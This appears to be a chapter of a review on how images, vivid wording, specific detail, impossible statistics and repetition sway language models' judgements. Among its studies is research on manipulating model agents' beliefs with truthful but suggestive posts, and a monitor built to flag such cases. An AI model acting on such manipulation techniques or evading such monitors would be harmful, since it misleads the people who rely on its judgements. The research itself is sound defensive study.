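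MIST has several limitations. It tests judgements about meaning rather than truth. Both images in each pair relate to the phrase, so the effect of an unrelated image is unknown. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. No person labelled the same sentence twice, so MIST doesn't measure how often people would change their own labels.

It is unclear why pictures raised ratings in the study of single words but not here. The instruction to ignore the image does not explain the difference, because MIST produced the same pattern when the prompt never mentioned the image. The reason may be that a whole sentence usually makes clear how to read a phrase, while a word on its own gives a model little context besides the picture. The word study also used older models.

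### Photographs of defendants

An earlier experiment also suggested that the presence of a picture can matter more than its content, this time in decisions that could affect someone's freedom. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B descriptions of 1,000 real defendants from Florida and asked them to predict whether each would commit another crime within two years. The researchers then added photographs from a research database, showing other people who matched the defendant's demographics. These photographs could not add any information about whether the defendant would reoffend.

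The models generally predicted fewer new crimes and became more accurate when they were shown a photograph of the defendant. For Black defendants, however, GPT-4o's accuracy did not change and Llama's fell. Without photographs, the models had predicted too many new crimes, so predicting fewer for everyone would tend to make them more accurate. In earlier work with the same photographs, people had also predicted fewer new crimes, and the explanation offered was that a face humanizes the defendant. But the models gave very similar results with a placeholder image that showed neither race nor gender, and with photographs assigned at random. Mallari and colleagues concluded that the presence of an image influenced the models more than its contents.

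Without further instructions, GPT-4o refused to answer most of the questions that came with photographs. The researchers therefore told the models, in the photograph experiments only, that they were a judge deciding how likely a person was to reoffend. The prompts with and without photographs thus also differed in their instructions, which could explain part or all of the reduction. The comparison between matching, random and placeholder images does not have this problem, and it still indicates that the particular face made little difference.

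Other results on empty images are mixed. A blank image had no significant effect on resharing in the study by Plebe and colleagues, but in the word-rating study, a plain white square cut the typical error of one model, Pixtral, on abstract words from 1.56 to 0.70. To measure how a picture's content affects a model, an experimenter therefore needs to compare the picture with a blank or unrelated image as well as with text alone.

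### Images in automated fact-checking

Fact-checking is a harder case because an image is sometimes the evidence. One claim in the collection used by *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) concerns an episode of *The Simpsons* in which the mayor, while in the Bahamas, announces that he has cancelled his trip there. A still from the episode bears directly on whether the claim is true. Many other images only repeat what is in the text or are portraits of someone involved.

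The researchers gave four models 2,442 claims and text that professional fact-checkers had selected as evidence. The models had to decide whether each claim was supported, refuted, or impossible to judge from the evidence. The models then repeated the task twice, first with an image that the fact-checkers had used and then with one that a search system had picked.

| Model | Accuracy with text only | With the fact-checkers' image | With an image found by search |
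|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% |

Images lowered accuracy in every case. The drop was under one percentage point for three of the models when the image came from fact-checkers, and larger when it came from an automatic search, which often returns unhelpful images. These models are no longer current, and the totals don't show whether images made them more likely to call claims true.

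As in MIST, the total changed little even though many individual verdicts changed. On a separate set of claims, adding images led GPT-4o to correct 51 wrong verdicts and abandon 61 right ones, a difference that chance could explain. Two annotators judged 80 of the 112 images involved unnecessary because they were redundant or irrelevant. Necessary images were significantly more common among the corrected verdicts than among the newly wrong ones. So GPT-4o benefited from some images that added information, but its verdicts also changed in response to many that added none.

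The researchers estimated the highest accuracy a model could reach by using images only when they help. They counted a claim as correct if the model got it right under any of the three conditions. GPT-4o reached 68.0% on this measure and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.2%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because a model whose answers vary at random will also score higher when only the best of three attempts counts.

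A practical version used two smaller models. The first wrote an assessment of whether the image was needed, and the second read this along with the evidence and gave the verdict. With the fact-checkers' evidence, the pair reached 61.2% accuracy, against 56.3% for the second model alone. Removing the images that the first model judged unnecessary gave only 57.4%, so most of the improvement came from the written assessment. The first model also analysed the claim and the text, so some of the gain may have little to do with images.

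### Vivid wording in models

A direct test of vivid prose would give a model the same claim and evidence in vivid and in plain wording, then compare the probabilities it assigns to the claim. No such experiment seems to have been published yet. Two studies come close, and neither suggests that vivid language is especially persuasive to models.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, began with 920 questions about pictures that eleven models had all answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. In one example, the highest bird in the picture is flying, but the emotional version of the message describes it as "nestled comfortably on the wooden surface" in a pose that suggests calm. Other versions repeated the false answer, gave a seemingly logical argument for it, or attributed it to an expert.

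After one emotional message, the models still answered correctly 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 43.5% after a logical argument. Emotional wording was the least effective of the four approaches, but it still caused a large drop from 100% accuracy, even though the picture contradicted the message. Text can evidently override an image, as well as the reverse. The experiment does not isolate vividness, because the emotional messages also made false statements about the picture and were not compared with plain versions of the same messages.

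The second study separated features of style more carefully, but it measured what models learn from text in training. For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages about animals, with each pair meant to differ in only one feature. In one passage of a pair on concreteness, a worker "felt the cold steel" of a vent and heard claws scraping. In the other, the worker opened the vent and noticed an animal moving. For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a model on 100 passages that had it and another on 100 that lacked it. They then measured how strongly each copy preferred answers favourable to animal welfare on 50 questions.

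Concrete sensory detail slightly weakened the preference. In Llama 3.2 1B, the score was 0.774 before this training, 0.742 after training on abstract passages, and 0.679 after training on concrete ones. The difference between concrete and abstract training in Mistral 7B was about the same size. Two other features associated with vivid writing, severe descriptions of harm and telling events as a story, strengthened the preference in both models. Emotional words also strengthened it in Llama, but the effect in Mistral was too small to be significant.

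Brazilek and Dunn suggest that models pick up positions from text that expresses them, which sensory description doesn't. But some of their pairs differ in more than style. In a pair on severity, one animal is bleeding from deep cuts and the other is resting unharmed. An injury is a reason for concern about an animal's welfare, so a model that responds to that difference isn't responding to vividness alone. The scores also measure a preference between moral and practical positions, and a model trained on a hundred passages may respond differently from one that reads a single vivid passage in its prompt.

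## Specific detail and numerical precision

Concrete details make a story easier to picture, but they also give it more ways to be wrong. Suppose one person says that macadamias and peaches belong to the same family, and another adds that farmers therefore graft macadamia branches onto peach trees. The second story is easier to imagine but less likely to be true, because it needs both the first claim and the grafting to be true.

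### The conjunction rule and the Linda problem

By the multiplication rule, for any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The probability of B given A cannot be larger than 1, so A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone (the *conjunction rule*). Small doubts about several details can make the whole story much less probable. If the core of a story has a probability of 80%, and each of five further details has a 90% chance of being true given everything before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 47%.

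In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often break this rule. Their best-known example describes Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. People are asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. They tend to choose the second option, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*. If someone like Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 90% of such bank tellers are active feminists, the second option has a probability of 4.5%. The extra detail lowers the probability, but the option seems more plausible because the detail fits the description of Linda.

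Some of these answers may come from a misunderstanding rather than an error about probability. Next to the second option, "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. That has a probability of 0.5% on the same figures, so the second option would be the right answer. But such a misunderstanding doesn't explain why some language models get the question right for Linda and wrong for somebody else in a problem of the same form.

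### Detail as a sign of knowledge

By the conjunction rule, a detailed account of a robbery can never be more probable than the bare claim that a robbery happened. The detail can still be evidence for that claim. Someone who saw a robbery can usually say more about it than someone who is guessing, so a detailed account may deserve more trust than a vague one.

In the late 1980s, the psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found that mock jurors were more likely to judge a defendant guilty when a prosecution eyewitness recalled trivial details, such as which items a customer had bought in a shop. The jurors seem to have inferred that the witness had a good memory in general. But remembering someone's shopping is different from remembering their face, and a witness who was looking at the shopping may have paid less attention to the face. A lying witness can also easily make up details.

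Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions along with passages that contained the right answer, in either a highly detailed or a general version. The models stated higher confidence after reading the detailed version, but their answers were not always more accurate. Kim and colleagues count the detailed version as stronger evidence, so by their standard the models were right to become more confident. But a language model had written the passages on request, so the amount of detail was not a sign of how well the writer knew the subject. A reader who didn't know how the passages were written might reasonably take it as one.

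The same researchers also gave the models arithmetic problems with worked solutions whose steps were wrong but whose final answer was right. GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence was 0.988 with these solutions, 0.998 with correct ones and 0.740 with none. The faulty steps apparently raised its confidence almost as much as sound ones. GPT-4o's confidence was lower with the faulty solutions (0.830) than with no solution (0.924). The difference between the two models suggests that some models can detect when a detailed argument is unsound.

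### Famous problems and edited versions

The Linda problem has appeared in so many books and articles that a model can learn the answer without learning the rule. To test for this, *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of problems that had the same logic but differed in a few words. It counted the pairs in which a model solved only the original and the pairs in which it solved only the edited version. If the edits made no difference, the two counts should be about equal.

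In one example from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered a conjunction problem correctly when the prompt included the Linda problem as a worked example, but incorrectly when "Bob" replaced "Linda" in that example. Another pair of problems describes Kai, a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. Both ask whether Kai is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker with one extra detail. In one version he also participates in cultural preservation organizations, and in the other he learns to play the ukulele. The conjunction rule applies equally to both, but only the first detail matches the description. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models they tested, which are now old, owed much of their success on classic problems to superficial patterns.

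A year later, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar weakness in models that reason at length before answering. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few characters in each to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, but proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is clearly yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

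The models did well on the famous puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, where they often repeated steps from the harder solution. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, such as by turning the chameleons into football fans. The models could therefore solve problems of this kind, but their memory of the original seems to have interfered. These results show that a right answer to a famous question can be weak evidence of understanding, though the puzzles don't involve the conjunction rule.

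In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked models ten questions that psychologists had used to reveal biased beliefs in people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, a smaller model of the same generation answered five, and an older model answered two. Larger and newer models were generally more rational on these questions. However, the questions came from a well-known literature, so better recall of that literature could explain some of the improvement.

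*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest difference between a famous problem and an edited one. The study tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that makes quick decisions for other software and returns a choice with probabilities instead of written text. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times. On an edited version, which also asked whether a person more likely has some occupation or has that occupation and belongs to an activist group, it chose the wrong answer all 500 times. It gave the right answer an average probability of less than 3%, and its average confidence was about 95%.

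Asking a model one question 500 times shows only that its answer to that question is stable, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios that varied in subject, wording, language and how plausible the added detail was. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, its accuracy switched between 0% and 100% depending on which answer came first. These results are consistent with the model responding to the wording of each problem rather than applying a general rule. They don't prove that it had memorized the original question, and it was also right every time on adapted versions of three classic verbal puzzles. The results also don't show how a chatbot that can work through the problem in writing would do.

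Jev was also sensitive to an irrelevant number. It had to recommend a prison sentence of three to nine months for shoplifting after reading the total someone had rolled with two dice. The roll should have had no effect, but Jev's average recommendation was 6.25 months when the total was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. Legal professionals in an earlier experiment shifted much more, from 5.28 to 7.81 months for the same two totals.

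### Details that a reader fills in

Readers also add details of their own, usually to connect things they have read. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether models treat such connections as established facts. They used 1,090 rumours that had circulated on Twitter during six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. For each rumour, fourteen models read truthful posts that suggested the rumour without establishing it. Each model first gave its account of what had happened, then was shown the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it.

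Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku at 42% and Qwen2.5-3B at 55%. The older Claude 3 Haiku accepted them 92% of the time. None of the models is among the strongest available today.

One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The posts placed him at the scene near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded from this that he had died first, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. (In fact, the gunmen killed Merabet while they were escaping, after they had killed people inside the building.)

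The posts provide some evidence for the rumour. Twelve people died in the attack, so if each was equally likely to have died first, the odds that Merabet did were 1 to 11. Suppose the first victim is four times as likely as a later one to have been at the scene at the start. The odds become 4 to 11, a probability of about 27%, so the rumour is more likely than before but still probably false. By the conjunction rule, "he was there, he died, and he died first" also cannot be more probable than "he was there and he died". The model added a detail that made the story more coherent, then accepted that detail as if it had read it.

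The acceptance rates may overstate how often models made this error. The models had to say whether the posts "supported" a rumour, and evidence can support a claim without making it probable. They also had to answer true or false, with no option to say they were unsure, and some of the rumours were unverified rather than false. The models often stated confidence above 0.8, but this doesn't show whether the rates are too high, because they were rating their own earlier description of events and not the rumour.

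Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help either of the two small models tested this way. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, it raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% in DeepSeek-R1-7B. Combining answers did not help much either. A majority vote among five copies of a model still accepted 60% to 75% of rumours, depending on the model family. A separate judge, which saw both the posts and the five reports, accepted 58% to 70%. The five copies all read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

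Hu and colleagues also looked for signs in a model's reactions that it was being misled. From each set of posts, they removed the one that most increased the model's belief in the rumour when read alone. This changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of sets on average, compared with 4.8% after removing another post at random. But the influence of individual posts varied just as much in artificial examples where the text did establish a claim, so the size of a post's influence does not show whether it is good evidence or invites a bad inference.

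### Checking for direct support

For that reason, Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks what each post establishes. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorts the posts into those that would prove the claim if accurate, those that only make it plausible, those that count against it, and those that are irrelevant. For example, reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, while an official closure notice would prove it if accurate.

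The monitor then calculates how strongly the posts promote the claim:

score = (proving + plausible − opposing) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

The monitor limits the score to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no single post proves the claim. Suppose four of seven posts make the claim plausible, one counts against it and two are irrelevant. The score is (0 + 4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, so the monitor raises an alarm. It would not raise one if one of the four posts were instead an official notice that proved the claim.

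The researchers tried this with four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims. When the alarm went off, they warned the model that none of the posts established the claim. They also let models answer "uncertain". They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a second test, with fictional names and newly written posts, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

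These gains are less impressive than they look, because a model that accepted nothing would be right about all 158 rumours and score 66%. In the test with fictional names, the four models scored between 68% and 77% with the monitor's help, and every model did worse with the real names. Some of the improvement may have come from the option to answer "uncertain" rather than the warning.

With the real names, the monitor found direct support for 39% of the true claims and 6% of the rumours. Finding direct support therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favour of a claim. Finding none has a ratio of 0.61/0.94, or about 0.65, which is only weak evidence against the claim, so the monitor's alarm is a reason to look further rather than to decide that the claim is false.

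The monitor misses so many true claims partly because it considers each post separately. Two altitude readings can together show that a plane descended rapidly, even though neither does so alone. To handle such cases, a monitor would have to check that the posts are about the same plane and check each step of the argument.

### Statistics that cannot be right

Numbers are details that a reader can often check. People tend to take a precise figure as a sign that the speaker is confident, and precision can be a fair sign of careful measurement. But some figures are more precise than their measurement allows. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice such figures when weighing several sources.

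In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and then had to give its own. In the venture capital version, the model estimated what share of its customers a company keeps; in the marketing version, the return on advertising; and in the public health version, how many people had a disease. A senior colleague, an outside institution and a third party each gave little more than a number. The fourth source was an analyst, whose message came in six forms.

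| Form of the analyst's message | Example from the venture capital version |
|---|---|
| Figure alone | 75% of customers stay |
| Sound method, no statistics | The same, from 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% |
| Misapplied jargon, no statistics | 75%, after a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
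| Misapplied jargon with a statistic | The same, with a measure of fit that has no bearing on the estimate |

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because of who happened to be sampled. For a share p measured on n customers, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, this is √(0.1875/2,400), or about 0.0088. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of roughly 3.5 percentage points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly sixty times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require a sample of about eight million customers.

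The flaws in the other two domains take more knowledge to spot. In the marketing version, the analyst compared seven regions that had the advertisements with seven that didn't, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test based on reshuffling the groups cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the public health version, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and clinical cases, but both measurements are too noisy for a correlation above about 0.75.

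### How much the models relied on the analyst

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the *Source Preference Index*:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure, and c is the average of the other sources. If the analyst's figure is 75% and the other sources give 45%, 48% and 45%, then a is 75% and c is 46%. An estimate of 46% gives an index of 0, meaning the model gave no weight to the analyst's figure. The index rises to 0.5 at an estimate of 60.5% and to 1 at 75%, where the model gave no weight to the other sources.

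The researchers ran more than a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. When the analyst disagreed with all the others, describing a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with giving a figure alone. Much of this increase was reasonable, since only the analyst had described a real analysis. Revealing a source's conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average, although such a conflict is often a good reason to trust a source less.

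Adding impossible statistics to the method increased influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. For example, if the index were 0.40 with the method alone and 0.50 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.47 with impossible ones. A rational reader who checked the numbers would give the impossible statistics no weight, and might trust the analyst less, because someone who reports an impossible interval has made a mistake or made something up.

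Misapplied jargon, by contrast, had almost no effect on the models' estimates, so technical words alone apparently did not influence them. In an earlier experiment, a meaningless equation did make research seem better to people without mathematical training. But the jargon messages were also shorter than the sound ones and gave less information about the data, which may partly explain the result. OLMo was an exception when asked which source was most credible. It picked the analyst 78% of the time with misapplied jargon, compared with 9% for a figure alone.

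### Spotting an error and acting on it

The models could often find the errors when they saw only the analyst's message and were told to review it. All six identified the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the marketing error more than 23% of the time. The models mostly could not spot this error, so their trust in the marketing analyst was not a failure to use what they knew.

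These rates also come from a task that invited criticism, and the models found fault with every valid message as well. Naming a flaw when told to look for one doesn't establish that a model can tell good statistics from bad ones in general.

The overall figure was 74%, but it differed greatly between domains. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would mean equal weight. This measure includes trials in which other sources agreed with the analyst.

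| Model | Venture capital: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Public health: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
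| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In venture capital, where the error is easiest to see, the impossible interval gave the analyst no advantage with Opus and Sonnet and almost none with GPT-5.4. These models gave the analyst about the same weight as when there were no statistics, which is at least roughly correct. In public health, every model gave more weight to the impossible correlation than to the valid one. A correlation of 0.97 would be better evidence than 0.71 if it were real, so a model that doesn't check whether it is possible will give it more weight. Most of these models could identify the problem when they were shown the message alone.

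In their written reasoning, the models sometimes identified an error but then disregarded it. In the venture capital version, Opus questioned the interval in 15% of trials, Sonnet in 29% and Haiku in 24%. In those trials, they still endorsed the analyst 65%, 48% and 77% of the time, respectively. In one trial, Opus described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow" but still called the analyst's figure the most rigorous and adopted it in full. These figures may understate how often the models questioned the interval, because the automated judge that classified the reasoning missed some of the milder doubts that a person found in a sample.

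Endorsing the analyst after noticing the error can be rational. The interval could be a typo in an otherwise sound analysis, and the other sources provided little evidence. But the models generally didn't investigate whether it was a typo or explain why the rest of the analysis deserved trust.

### What the models represented internally

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo using *probes*, which are simple classifiers built to detect a piece of information in that activity. They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another to see whether the model represented the information in a general way. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

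A probe for whether the analyst's method was sound or misapplied scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were valid or impossible scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read only the analyst's message, the scores for valid versus impossible statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers concluded that the models have a signal for invalid numbers but lose it when they combine several sources.

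The evidence for that signal is weaker than for the one about method. Some of the probes trained on isolated messages gave systematically reversed answers in a new domain, and the researchers counted this as successful separation. That is reasonable as evidence that the information was present, but the reversal means that the models did not represent "impossible" in the same way across domains. The information also did not vanish completely with four sources, since a probe could still distinguish the two kinds of interval in OLMo almost perfectly within venture capital alone. That probe may only have picked up the unusual digits, rather than a judgement that they were impossible.

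The researchers also tested where in Qwen's network the analyst's wording affected its estimate. They scrambled the model's representation of the wording, then restored it one layer at a time. The results were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. Parts of the network increased the analyst's influence when the method was sound and reduced it when the jargon didn't fit, but no part made a similar correction for impossible numbers. OLMo had the same weakness at every stage of post-training that the researchers tested.

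### Asking models to check the numbers

If a model can spot an error but doesn't look for it, an instruction might fix the problem. Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. The first told models to evaluate all sources critically, and the second told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. A real user usually couldn't provide such a checklist, because writing it requires knowing in advance what might be wrong.

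The first instruction made little difference to trust in the impossible statistics. The table gives the Source Preference Index for the other two.

| Model | No instruction: valid / impossible | Verify statistics: valid / impossible | Checklist: valid / impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
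| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, meaning less trust in all evidence, good or bad. That description fits Sonnet well. The instruction to verify statistics lowered Sonnet's trust in valid statistics by 0.17 and in impossible ones by 0.15. The checklist lowered both further.

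It fits some of the other results less well. When told to verify statistics, Opus reduced its trust in the impossible ones by 0.24 and in the valid ones by only 0.05. With the checklist, GPT-5.4 reduced its trust by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. The checklist made Qwen and OLMo trust the analyst more, whether the statistics were valid or impossible. It also widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. But none of them reached selective discounting, which would mean trusting the impossible statistics less and the valid ones as much as before.

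## Fluent wording and repetition

Smooth wording and repetition can make a claim seem more likely to be true. Neither gives a reader anything to check, whereas a reader can check whether a confidence interval is possible. Psychologists usually explain both effects by fluency. For a language model, the closest available measure is *perplexity*, or how poorly the model predicts a text. Legibility, repetition and perplexity are easy to confuse, but the evidence about them differs a great deal.

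### Legible print and rhyme

The best-known experiment on legibility varied only the colour of the text. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white background. The students judged more statements true when the text was blue or red, which stood out well, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. The colour of a sentence is no evidence of where a city is (its likelihood ratio is 1), so it should have made no difference. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

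In two online experiments reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When they combined their results with earlier ones, the effect of colour contrast on truth judgments looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

Rhyme can also make a sentence flow. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, compared unfamiliar rhyming sayings with non-rhyming versions that had the same meaning. People judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned them to separate a saying's poetry from its meaning, so people could partly correct for rhyme once warned.

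Rhyming sentences may persuade people partly because they are easy to process and partly because they sound like proverbs, which people may trust as inherited wisdom. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) describe how American students judged a familiar saying about opposites attracting more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence that made the same claim. Yet "Birds of a feather flock together" is just as familiar and has the opposite meaning, so familiarity cannot show which saying is more accurate.

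### The illusory truth effect

Repeating a statement can make people believe it more, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later judge the truth of a mix of old and new statements.

The effect of repetition is much better established than the effect of legibility. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.37). This estimate is corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The correction matters because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant result, which suggests that some unsuccessful ones were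 never published. An older meta-analysis, which did not use the newer methods, gave estimates between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on whether it compared repeated statements with their own earlier ratings or with new statements.

The size of the effect depends mostly on what happens when people first encounter a statement. It was 0.42 when participants did something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting the statement was, but only 0.10 when they judged whether it was true. If something indicated at that point that the statement was false, the effect reversed to −0.18, so people believed repeated statements slightly less than new ones. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Repetition also raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, so it did not help people tell them apart.

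It is less clear what happens when people already know the answer. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested two accounts that Lisa Fazio and colleagues had proposed. In the first account, people search their memory and find the right answer with probability K. If they don't find it, they go by how easy or familiar the statement seems with probability F, and say "true". Otherwise they guess "true" with probability G. This gives

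P(says "true" | statement true) = K + (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

P(says "true" | statement false) = (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

In the first account, the difference between the two lines is K, whatever F is, so repetition makes people say "true" more often without making them any worse at telling true statements from false ones. In the second account, people search their memory only if they don't first rely on ease. The difference is then (1 − F)K, which shrinks as F grows.

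Suppose K is 0.6, G is 0.5, and F is 0 for new statements. Both accounts then predict that people will call 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones true. If repetition raises F to 0.2, both predict 84% for true statements. For false statements, the first account predicts 24%, and the second, where ease overrides knowledge, predicts 36%.

In three experiments, Schmidt and Heck found support for the second account, but they could not rule out the first, because it also fits the results if people know true statements better than false ones, or the reverse. They warn that F may reflect recognition, or how well the ideas in a statement fit together, instead of ease.

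### Is perplexity like the feeling of ease?

The usual explanation of these effects relies on how easy a claim feels to process. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people notice this ease but are less sensitive to where it comes from. A coherent argument is easy to follow, and so is a sentence heard yesterday. Someone who cannot tell these two sources apart may take both kinds of ease as signs of truth.

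Perplexity is a calculation. If a model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity resembles fluency in some ways. Common words and conventional phrasing lower it, and so does repetition, because a model can easily predict a sentence that has already appeared in its prompt. But low perplexity does not mean less processing, since a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for a predictable token as for a surprising one. The colour of a text has no effect on a model that receives only the words. Researchers can calculate the perplexity of a claim, but a model need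 not use it when judging whether the claim is true.

Perplexity also depends on what a text says. "Paris is the capital of France" is more predictable than "Lyon is the capital of France", largely because writers tend to state the true version. Low perplexity can therefore be evidence that a claim is true, much as fluency can be for people. To test whether a model misuses this evidence, an experimenter has to change only the wording and keep the claim the same.

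A preference for predictable text matters when models judge other models' answers. If correct answers tend to be more predictable than wrong ones, a judge that favours predictable answers is partly favouring correct ones. But once the judge has confirmed that two answers are both correct, their predictability gives no further evidence of correctness, and preferring the more predictable one is a matter of style.

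### Which web pages convinced older models

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, looked for effects of readability and perplexity in real web pages. They asked five now-obsolete models contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they gave the model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to use only that text. A passage's *win rate* was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

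Readability, calculated from word and sentence length, did not correlate with win rate in any model. Perplexity had a small effect that varied between models. With Llama 2, for example, passages with low perplexity won slightly more often. Relevance, meaning how closely the passage matched the question, was a much stronger predictor in every model except GPT-4.

The result for perplexity is hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues calculated it with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, so they measured how predictable the passages were to GPT-2, not to the models choosing between them. The passages also contained different facts, so the models might have chosen a passage because it had better evidence.

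The researchers therefore also edited passages directly. Changes of style, such as a more technical or more objective tone, mostly had no effect or made a passage less convincing. But passages won noticeably more often when the researchers added an opening line stating that the text was about the question, even though that line contained no evidence. A passage does have to be relevant to help answer a question, but these models seem to have given weight to the mere statement that it was relevant.

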